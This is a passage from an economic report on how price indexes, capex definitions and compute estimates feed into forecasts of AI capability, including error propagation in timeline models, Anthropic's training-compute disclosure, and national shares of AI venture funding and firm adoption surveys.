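| US producer price index | Electronic computers | Up 1.6% in total from February 2023 to March 2026 |
| US consumer price index, as used in the national accounts | Software and accessories | Down 5.3% a year on average over 25 years; up 14.5% in the year to May 2026 |
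| Korinek and McKelvey, derived from their totals | Rent per H100-equivalent, all US AI chips | Down 22% a year, 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Purchase price per unit of computing power, new chips | Down 33% a year, 2023 to 2025 |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Inference at a fixed level of performance | Down 94% a year |

The computer index in the first row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026). It moved by a thousandth of a point between December 2025 and February 2026, although memory chips were getting much more expensive. This suggests the index relies on few price reports or that the reported prices seldom change. Dividing server spending by an index this flat would count almost none of the improvement in AI chips as extra quantity.

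The consumer software index has different problems. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) found in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* that it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent between November 2025 and March 2026. Part of the rise came from flash drives, whose prices increased about 70 percent. The index includes them, but the spending category it adjusts does not. The index also tracks the price of the same product without adjusting for new features. When a software company adds an AI assistant and raises its subscription price, the index records the whole increase as inflation.

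Epoch AI's measure is the closest to what a forecast of computing power needs. It covers new purchases, so it responds faster to new chips than Korinek and McKelvey's average, which includes all chips in use. But it uses chips' rated peak speed, and real performance also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents may therefore understate how quickly developers' ability to serve users is growing.

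### Why prices rose in 2026

The long decline in official computer prices reversed in 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* reports that consumer prices for video and information processing equipment rose 12.2 percent in the year to July 2026, after falling 6.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. It attributes the change mainly to demand from AI rather than to tariffs.

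Businesses faced similar increases. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, found record annual rises in producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components (26 percent in April) and for computers and peripherals (7.8 percent in February). Semiconductor import prices rose by 33 percent in logarithmic terms between January and October, according to Econbrowser's *October Import Prices Up* (2026). This is equivalent to an ordinary increase of about 39 percent. The import price index is in principle adjusted for quality.

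The main cause is a shortage of memory resulting from its heavy use in AI servers. Counterpoint Research's *US inflation numbers show impact of memory shortage on PC prices* links this shortage to the higher price of ordinary computers. Memory chips that sold for $100 cost $300 six months later, according to The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US* (2026).

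Renting also became more expensive. One-year contracts for an H100 rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. At the higher price, a fixed budget buys 28 percent fewer hours. Sources in China described a smaller price rise of 20 to 30 percent, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*.

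A forecaster who expects chips to become steadily cheaper risks overstating how much computing power the 2026 spending boom will buy. Analysts' consensus is that hyperscaler capex will grow by 87 percent in 2026. If the share spent on chips stays the same, the computing power bought will grow 2.8-fold if performance per dollar improves by 49 percent, its average annual rate since 2023, and 1.9-fold if performance per dollar doesn't improve.

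Performance per dollar also improved unevenly around that 49 percent average. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and uses a single price for almost every chip, so it could not show a price increase in 2026 for a chip already on sale.

Applying the 39 percent rise in import prices to AI chips would be just as wrong, because the import index covers all kinds of semiconductors and AI buyers are still moving to more powerful models. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power they contained doubled. A sensible forecast would use a range of prices for 2026 and allow for another jump in performance per dollar once Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

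### Counting benchmark gains as output

Korinek and McKelvey's 94 percent fall is much larger than any of the hardware figures because it also includes better algorithms. Their data record the cheapest model available each week at each level of benchmark performance. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text, and the price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, a 35-fold gain in tokens per dollar. Because answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, Korinek and McKelvey reduce the gain to 16-fold, which is equivalent to the 94 percent fall.

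Other estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models. Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. Replacing Korinek and McKelvey's 16-fold decline with the range from *The Price of Progress* would lower their estimate of growth in American AI output in 2024 from 2,290 percent to about 950–1,570 percent.

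Statisticians already count an increase in a computer's speed as an increase in quantity, which is an argument for treating improvements in AI models the same way. Leaving quality out would assume that a 2025 model is worth no more per dollar than a 2023 one. Barbarino and colleagues compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a range of benchmarks and used the improvements to adjust the consumer software index. In one scenario, this adjustment and the removal of flash drives together offset well over half of the index's rise.

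One objection is that benchmarks measure what a model can do, not what its users gain. The blog Conversable Economist argues that beyond some point, extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a short email may gain nothing from a model that solves harder mathematics problems. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

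They estimate that the AI sector created about $251 billion of value in 2025 at current prices. In 2023 prices, with their quality adjustments, it created $31 trillion, roughly the size of the whole American economy. The $31 trillion makes sense as an index of how much AI work the sector could do compared with 2023, but not as an amount that buyers would have paid.

Forecasts of AI capability do need to account for better algorithms. The usual measure is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Korinek and McKelvey use an earlier estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given quality falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with the 3.1-fold growth in physical computing power, this means effective compute for training grows roughly 9-fold a year.

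The 16-fold gain in inference is per dollar and already includes cheaper computing, so it should be multiplied by the growth in spending, which was about 2.4-fold. This gives the reported 39-fold growth in inference output. Multiplying it by the growth in computing power would count the improvement in chips twice and give 50-fold.

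## Carrying measurement error into forecasts of AI capability

A spending figure enters a forecast of AI capability as one of four terms that multiply to give effective compute:

Effective compute = spending × computing power per dollar × share used for AI development × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer pays $10 billion a year for computing, that covers about 490,000 H100-equivalents at the 2025 rental value of $20,500 each. If it uses half of them for research, it has about 245,000 for building better models. If its algorithms need only a third as much computing as a year ago, those chips can do as much as about 730,000 running last year's methods.

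Growth rates multiply in the same way. At recent yearly rates (2.4-fold for spending, 1.3-fold for computing power per dollar and threefold for algorithmic efficiency), effective compute grows about ninefold a year if the research share holds steady.

Forecasters often treat a developer's share of the world's AI computing power as fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. If the world total triples while a developer's share rises from 10 to 13 percent, the developer's computing power grows 3.9-fold. A forecast that held the share at 10 percent would underestimate the developer's resulting computing power by almost a quarter.

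It is also hard to say which computing counts as development. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer, so computing that serves customers can increase capability too. In one worked example in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, letting an AI model use 100 times as much computing per task increases capability as much as a tenfold increase in training computing. Beyond a certain point, further gains require a larger training run.

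### How an error moves the date

If effective compute starts at level E and multiplies by G every year, it reaches a threshold T after this many years:

Years = ln(T ÷ E) ÷ ln(G)

If the starting level is wrong by a constant factor k, the forecast date moves by ln(k) ÷ ln(G) years, where ln is the natural logarithm, however distant the threshold is. At ninefold annual growth, an estimate that is twice the true level brings the date forward by 0.69 ÷ 2.20 years, or about four months.

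| Level error | Shift at ninefold yearly growth | Shift at threefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 1 month | 2 months |
| 2-fold | 4 months | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| 16-fold | 15 months | 30 months |

The threefold column applies to thresholds in physical computing power, which don't count improvements in algorithms. The error in the last row is as large as the gap between the two estimates of the EU's AI investment. Even an error that large would shift a forecast by little more than a year at ninefold growth, though neither estimate is a sensible input for a forecast.

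A level error can also cancel. If the threshold is 10,000 times the computing power a developer has today, and the forecaster measures both with the same inflated series, the ratio is still right. The error matters when the threshold comes from somewhere else, such as a fixed number in a law.

Errors in growth rates do not cancel, and they shift the forecast date more the further away the threshold is. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective compute takes 4.2 years to rise 10,000-fold. A forecaster who enters 2.4-fold growth for computing power gets total growth of 7.2-fold a year and a forecast of 4.7 years, about half a year too late. For a 100-fold rise, the same mistake delays the forecast by less than three months. Forecasters make this mistake when they use the growth of spending in place of the growth of computing power.

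Independent errors in separate terms partly offset one another. Suppose spending is typically off by a factor of 1.5, computing power per dollar by 1.3 and the research share by 1.4. Their product is then typically off by a factor of about 1.8, which moves the forecast date by about three months. If all three errors went in the same direction, the factor would be 2.7 and the shift would be five and a half months. Some errors do occur together. When chip prices rise, as they did in 2026, spending goes up, and a forecaster who converts it at the previous year's prices overstates computing power.

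### The residual problem

Nobody measures algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much effective compute must have grown to explain the improvement in AI systems, divide out the growth in physical computing power, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress. If they overstate the growth in computing power, they understate algorithmic progress by the same factor, so the error doesn't affect their estimate of total growth in effective compute.

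| | True growth per year | Forecaster's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2.25-fold |
| **Effective compute** | **9-fold** | **9-fold** |
| Computing power, after its growth halves | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
| **Effective compute, after the slowdown** | **5.2-fold** | **4.5-fold** |

Halving the growth of computing power here means that each doubling takes twice as long. The forecaster's predictions are perfect before the slowdown, so a good record is no evidence that the split is right. After the slowdown, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.6 years, but the forecaster expects 6.1 because they overstated the growth of computing power. A forecaster who understated it, attributing 2.4-fold annual growth to computing power and 3.75-fold to other sources, would expect the 10,000-fold rise about four months too early.

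Spending growth often speeds up or slows down. Analysts expect hyperscaler capex to grow about half as fast in 2027 as in 2026, so a hidden error of this kind could appear soon.

Some errors in the split come from how people classify work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, describes engineers who work hard to keep ever larger groups of chips running at the same fraction of their peak speed. Outsiders see only that the company has more computing power, so they count the engineers' work as growth in compute. The little data available fits this account. In Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition*, the fraction of peak speed achieved in training rose by only about 10 percent a year across 22 models.

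Spending on data causes an error in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better training data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on the practice tasks they use in training. Forecasts based on hardware figures omit this spending, so they count the resulting gains as free improvements in algorithms. If developers cut their data budgets, "algorithmic" progress could slow without any change in the hardware figures.

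### Random errors in compute data

A regression can separate the effects of computing power and algorithmic progress by comparing many models of different sizes and release dates. It estimates how much capability rises with training compute, and how much it rises over time when compute stays the same. A constant error in the compute figures, such as doubling every estimate, does not distort these results. Random errors make the estimated effect of compute too small, which is called attenuation bias.

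Suppose models released at about the same time typically differ fourfold in their true training compute, and public estimates of that compute are typically wrong by a factor of two. The regression's estimate of compute's effect is then only 80 percent of the true effect.

The regression counts the missing effect as algorithmic progress, because compute has grown over time and any growth in capability not attributed to compute is attributed to the release date. If compute and algorithms each actually improve threefold a year, the regression puts algorithmic progress at about 5.2-fold. As in the residual problem, the regression still fits past data but gives wrong forecasts when spending slows. After the slowdown in the table, the forecaster would expect effective compute to grow 5.8-fold a year, when the true figure is 5.2-fold.

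Adding more models with data of the same quality makes the 80 percent more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 100. Forecasters do better using a small group of models whose training compute is known, or explicitly correcting for the size of the measurement errors.

### Forecasts that depend on investment data

Published forecasts differ greatly in how much they rely on spending.

| Forecast | Main input | Dependence on investment data |
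|---|---|---|
| Task length under a compute slowdown (2025) | OpenAI's past and projected spending on computing | High |
| *AI 2027* compute forecast (2025) | Chip production and how developers share the chips | Moderate |
| GATE (2025) | Assumptions about technology and the economy | Low, mainly for starting values |
| AI Futures Project update (November 2026) | Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research | Low |

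*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses spending most directly. It forecasts the *time horizon*, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model has two parts. Task length depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on how much computing researchers have for experiments. When computing power for research grows more slowly, fewer experiments also slow the improvement of algorithms. Since task length and computing power both grew at steady rates in the past, the model reduces to one line, in which all growth rates are in logarithms:

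Future growth in task length = (past growth in task length ÷ past growth in compute) × future growth in compute

For OpenAI, the two past growth rates were nearly equal, so their ratio is close to 1. Task length in the model therefore grows about as fast as the computing power available for research.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028. This moved the forecast date for AI that can complete one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033. If each increase in effective compute also brings a smaller gain than the last, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

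Anyone can rerun the formula with other spending figures. The table uses a ratio of 1 and assumes that each year a dollar will continue to buy 1.3 times as much computing power as it did the year before.

| Yearly growth in spending on research computing | Growth in computing power | Doubling time of task length | Time for a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (about the past trend) | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 3.9 years |
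| 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 4.8 years |
| 1.65-fold (Microsoft's capex, fiscal 2025 to 2026) | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 6.0 years |
| 1.42-fold (consensus for hyperscaler capex in 2027) | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 7.5 years |
| No growth | 1.3-fold | 32 months | 17.6 years |

Capex is only a stand-in here, because developers rent much of their computing and can raise the share they use for research. Still, the table shows how much an error in measured growth can change a forecast. Mixing two definitions made Microsoft's capex appear to grow almost threefold. At that rate, the 100-fold increase would take 3.4 years, compared with 6.0 years at the rate calculated with matching definitions.

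Understating annual spending growth by ten percentage points moves the forecast date more when growth is slow. If spending doubles each year but the forecaster enters 90 percent growth, the date moves by about three months. If spending grows by 42 percent and the forecaster enters 32 percent, it moves by a year.

An error in the past figures has the opposite effect. If research compute had really grown 3.3-fold a year but the data showed fourfold growth, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.86. With spending that doubles each year, the forecast time to a 100-fold increase would then be 5.6 years instead of 4.8. Overstating past growth in compute therefore makes compute look less productive than it is. The paper's historical figures are open to such errors because they combine OpenAI's tax filings with outside estimates and rely on guesses about which chips the company used, at what prices and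 how fully. The results depend only on growth rates, so overstating or understating spending by the same proportion every year would not change them.

The paper's forecast dates now look too late. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, uses a task length of 87 hours for the model when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. A working month is about 170 hours, so the frontier was then about one doubling short of month-long tasks, which the paper's trend line reaches in 2029. The formula could account for that only if research computing had grown much faster than before. It is still useful for showing how errors in spending data carry into forecasts, but it predicts dates poorly.

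The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, starts from chip production rather than spending. It estimates how many AI chips factories can produce and how developers will divide them, and it projects that the world's stock will rise tenfold to 100 million H100-equivalents between March 2025 and December 2027. That path implies a stock of about 19 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million. Counting chips avoids most of the problems of converting capex, but if spending slumped, the forecast would be too high until chipmakers cut production.

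In GATE, by contrast, an imaginary planner chooses how much the economy invests in chips, research and everything else, so investment after the starting point is a result of the model. Real investment data mostly serve to set the starting values and to check whether the planner's choices resemble what companies do.

In GATE, one unit of effective compute costs 1 ÷ (H × S), where H is the computing power that a dollar buys and S is the efficiency of software. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new purchases. The price of computing also rises when the whole world buys quickly, because chip factories take time to expand. Doubling investment in a year therefore buys less than twice as much computing power, which a forecast misses if it converts spending to compute at a fixed price.

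The starting values in the GATE paper need updating. It values an H100 at about $30,000, but the average price per H100-equivalent in 2025 was about $12,500, so using the old price understates computing power per dollar by a factor of 2.4. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, this error delays the forecast by about five months.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts several times a year. Its original model uses METR's task lengths to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group made only slight changes in its next update.

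In November 2026 the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Everyone who wrote that update thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so better capex data would hardly have changed their conclusion. The doubling time for task length matters more, as the essay on Mythos Preview illustrates. Its author entered a one-month doubling time into the AI Futures model, left the other settings alone and got a forecast that AI able to automate all AI research would arrive in January 2027.

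### How fast algorithms improve

The algorithmic efficiency term has far wider error bars than the spending term. Epoch AI's essay collected estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The essay's best guess, which includes gains from post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues also estimate algorithmic progress as a residual. They measured how task length rises with training compute within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share algorithms. Task length rose by about 37 percent with each doubling of effective compute. They then calculated how much effective compute must have grown to explain METR's trend and removed the growth in training compute. This leaves algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent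 interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, bases its much higher estimate on how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. The post excludes private models whose training compute isn't public, and its author expects this to make the estimate too low.

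| Yearly algorithmic gain | Source | Time for a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute, if computing power triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 5.1 years |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 3.9 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 years |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.8 years |

The last column holds the threshold fixed, which exaggerates the differences. A forecaster who derives the threshold from past improvements in capability has to raise it when adopting a higher rate of algorithmic progress, because the higher rate implies that those improvements took more effective compute. Changing the rate but not the threshold is a common cause of forecast dates that are much too early or too late.

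Most of these studies are limited by the shortage of good compute data. To estimate algorithmic progress from published models, a researcher needs each model's release date, capability and training compute, and developers usually keep the training compute secret. One comparison avoids the problem because it uses two models trained with the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests an algorithmic gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

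### What Anthropic disclosed about training compute

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outside forecasters a rare check on their estimates. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the training compute for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and an H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ per second.

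In an earlier correction, Anthropic told the writer of an article that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the writer's note, which Willison (2025) reproduced. At $2 an hour per H100 and 40 percent of peak speed, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of 10²⁶.

The new statement led at least one outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, to cut his estimate of the hardware used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models from roughly 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, had put the training at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Part of the original discrepancy concerned the units. Older chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the same training run can have two FLOP counts that differ by a factor of two. Nesov also noted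 that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so its largest ones may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The effect on a forecast depends on whether outsiders overestimated all models equally. If they overestimated every model's training compute threefold, the growth rate is still right but the level is wrong, which matters when forecasting the date a fixed threshold will be crossed. Laws in California and New York define frontier models by 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's loss curves. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a threefold overestimate would put the crossing of that threshold almost nine months too early.

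If outsiders overestimated the training compute of recent models by a larger factor than that of older ones, they also overstated the growth of compute and understated algorithmic progress. For example, if public figures were 1.5 times too high for one year's models and 3 times too high for the next year's, compute growth would be overstated by a factor of two, and an algorithmic gain that looked sixfold would have been twelvefold. It is unclear from Anthropic's statement which of the two cases applies.

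Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure fits Kaplan's description. If training compute grew threefold a year and algorithms improved sixfold, algorithms accounted for 62 percent of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. Spending errors would then matter less than in the earlier example. Mistaking threefold growth in training compute for 2.4-fold would put the forecast date of a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute about three months too late, compared with almost six months when algorithms improve threefold.

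Kaplan's article also shows how much the remainder depends on the measure of capability. *Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's general capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A researcher who measured capability by loss would find no progress across the three models. The gains on the index came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practice tasks and are rewarded for doing them well.

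The two measures also diverge at OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in its capability scores. An estimate of algorithmic progress for 2026 could therefore be very high or fairly ordinary, depending on which measure a researcher used.

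The greatest difficulty for spending-based forecasts is that a developer's budget is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. At the same rental price and speed as before, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft alone commits it to about $7 billion a year, fifty times as much. To estimate the size of a training run from total spending, forecasters have to guess what fraction goes to the run, and that fraction can change from year to year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a newer model that took less compute to train than an older one while OpenAI's total computing power kept growing.

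The essay adds that training compute is hard to define. If a large model writes practice material for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's computing counts toward the smaller one's training. Forecasts of total research computing avoid this question because the total includes both.

### The case that compute still sets the pace

Kaplan's statement is compatible with including spending in forecasts. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but that he also considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it to run experiments, produce synthetic training data and do reinforcement learning. On this view, algorithmic progress dominates partly because companies spend heavily on the compute used to achieve it.

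If so, a fall in spending growth lowers forecast growth in both compute and algorithms. In the earlier slowdown, annual growth in computing power fell from 3-fold to 1.7-fold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute would take 5.6 years. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, it would take 8.4 years. That gap of almost three years is much larger than the half-year error from misreading the split between compute and algorithms.

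Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar case from recent data. METR had estimated that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing to test their ideas. Allowing for this effect lowers AI's share to below 50 percent.

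He uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI. If AI quadruples a company's research labor while its computing power stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If computing power also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. Doubling computing power alone makes progress 37 percent faster, which would turn a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency into a 4.5-fold one. In this model, a jump in spending raises both the amount of computing power and the rate of progress from then on.

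Some algorithms also have a larger advantage in larger training runs. Epoch AI's essay cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be a few old ideas that help more as training runs grow. That part of algorithmic progress would stop if spending stopped. But the experiment used tiny training runs, and the researchers had to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of large models.

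Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is real but small. He argues that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that training scale hardly changes in that time, so little of the gain they record comes from scale. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

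The main counterargument is that AI can replace some of the experiments as well as the researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it cannot, and they acknowledge that this rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more chips. Adding human researchers to their model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50. But they assume that the research staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and AI agents could add labor much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate and a plausible link to AI doing the research.

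The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself, because AI labor and computing power have grown together. A forecaster can run the forecast twice, once with algorithmic progress held at a constant rate and once with it tied to compute, and report both dates. The dates will differ only if spending departs from its past trend.

Better data on the research share would narrow the range further. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, 64 percent goes to research on capabilities and 19 percent to serving customers. They estimate that capping the research share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Under the level-error formula,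 a cut from 64 to 15 percent causes a delay of only eight months at ninefold growth. A forecaster would expect the longer delay if less computing also slowed algorithmic progress.

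## Judging claims about how widely AI investment has spread

Forecasts of AI capability depend mostly on how much companies spend on AI in total, but arguments about AI's economic effects often depend on who is spending and where. Commentators commonly claim that AI investment is concentrated in a few countries, that only AI producers are investing, and that adoption must be slow because AI barely shows up in GDP. Checking each claim requires different data, and the most quoted figures often measure something else.

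### National shares of AI funding

Firms in the United States received about 75 percent of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, while investors in the United States supplied 56 percent. The first figure is a share of the full total, $194 billion out of $258.7 billion. The second is $124 billion out of about $223 billion, because the OECD leaves out some $36 billion from investors whose country it could not identify. American investors supplied between 48 percent of the full total, if none of the unidentified money was American, and 62 percent, if all of it was.

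The investor share can mislead because the OECD divides each deal equally among its investors' countries, however much each country's investors paid. If American funds put $9 billion into a $10 billion round and investors from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands put in the other $1 billion, the data would credit each of the four countries with $2.5 billion. The five largest deals of 2025 made up almost a quarter of all AI venture capital, so the rule could shift national shares by several percentage points. It may also help explain why British investors appear to have supplied $20.7 billion when British firms raised only $13.8 billion.

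Investors' legal addresses distort the figures too. About 2 percent of the money came from the Cayman Islands, a share the OECD links to tax rules. A few large deals can swing smaller countries' shares from year to year. Three deals, for example, provided about half of the British total.

Venture capital is only one measure of where AI investment takes place, but other estimates from earlier sections put the American share at roughly the same level.

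| Measure | US share | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI venture capital received, 2025 (OECD) | 75% | Where the funded firms are based |
| AI computing power sold since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | Where the chips ended up |
| AI investment, 2026 forecast (Goldman Sachs) | About 58% | Where companies spend on data centers and equipment |
| AI venture capital supplied, 2025 (OECD) | 56% | Where the identified investors are based |

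The United States produces about a quarter of the world's GDP but accounts for a larger share of AI investment on every one of these measures. Small deals are more spread out across countries than large ones. The United States and China together received 80 percent of the venture money but only about 55 percent of the deals.

### What funding data miss

The claim that AI investment is concentrated in the United States and China is harder to check, because venture capital data describe China poorly. Chinese firms raised $13.9 billion in 2025, 5 percent of the total and less than firms in the European Union raised. But MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that uses OECD data, puts China's total for 2012 to 2024 at $276 billion, compared with $598 billion for the United States and $73 billion for the EU. China's 2025 figure is below its average for those years, about $21 billion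 a year.

Chinese AI investment may have fallen, or the money may have come from sources that the database doesn't track. MUFG notes that China relies more on state-guided capital. A government-backed fund that joins a startup's funding round would normally appear in the data, but a city that builds a computing center or an internet company that buys servers out of its profits would not. The figures also depend on what counts as AI. The OECD partly attributes the flat AI share of Chinese venture capital to growing investment outside AI, including in mobility and autonomous vehicles. That industry received the most AI venture capital from 2012 to 2022, so some of the investment that the OECD now classifies as non-AI could plausibly count as AI.

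The same gap affects any country where established firms or the state pay for AI. If startups in one country raise $10 billion to build a model and a telephone company in another spends $10 billion of its own cash on the same work, funding data show $10 billion for the first country and nothing for the second. Testing a claim about China therefore requires the capital spending of its large technology companies, payments by state funds and an estimate of chip deliveries. Adding all three would count some chips more than once, so the chip estimate works better as a check on the other two.

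The OECD uses a faulty comparison to illustrate the AI investment that venture capital figures miss. It compares its estimate of up to €294 billion of AI investment in the EU in 2023 with $123.6 billion of AI venture capital and finds that the first is about 2.4 times as large. But the venture capital figure covers the whole world, the €294 billion is the top of the published range, and the ratio divides euros by dollars. The European figure also includes a great deal of ordinary pay. Companies and governments surely spend more on AI than venture capitalists do, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much more.

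### Counting the firms that use AI

Capex data make AI investment look limited to a few technology companies. To find out whether other firms take part, analysts usually turn to adoption surveys. The most frequent American one is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a panel of 200,000 businesses, drawn from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that about 20,000 answered each round in late 2025. Between 10 and 11 percent of respondents did not know whether they had used AI.

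The question has had three wordings:

- Until the autumn of 2025, it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services."
- From November 17, 2025, it asked about AI used in any business function, which brought in marketing, administration and finance.
- Since October 19, 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the old name was artificial intelligence.

The first change in wording raised the measured rate from about 10 percent to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, although firms had not suddenly changed what they did. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 left a gap in the data just before the change. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a boom caused mostly by the new wording. The effect of the third wording is unknown, so figures collected since October 19, 2026 need a separate check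 before being joined to earlier ones.

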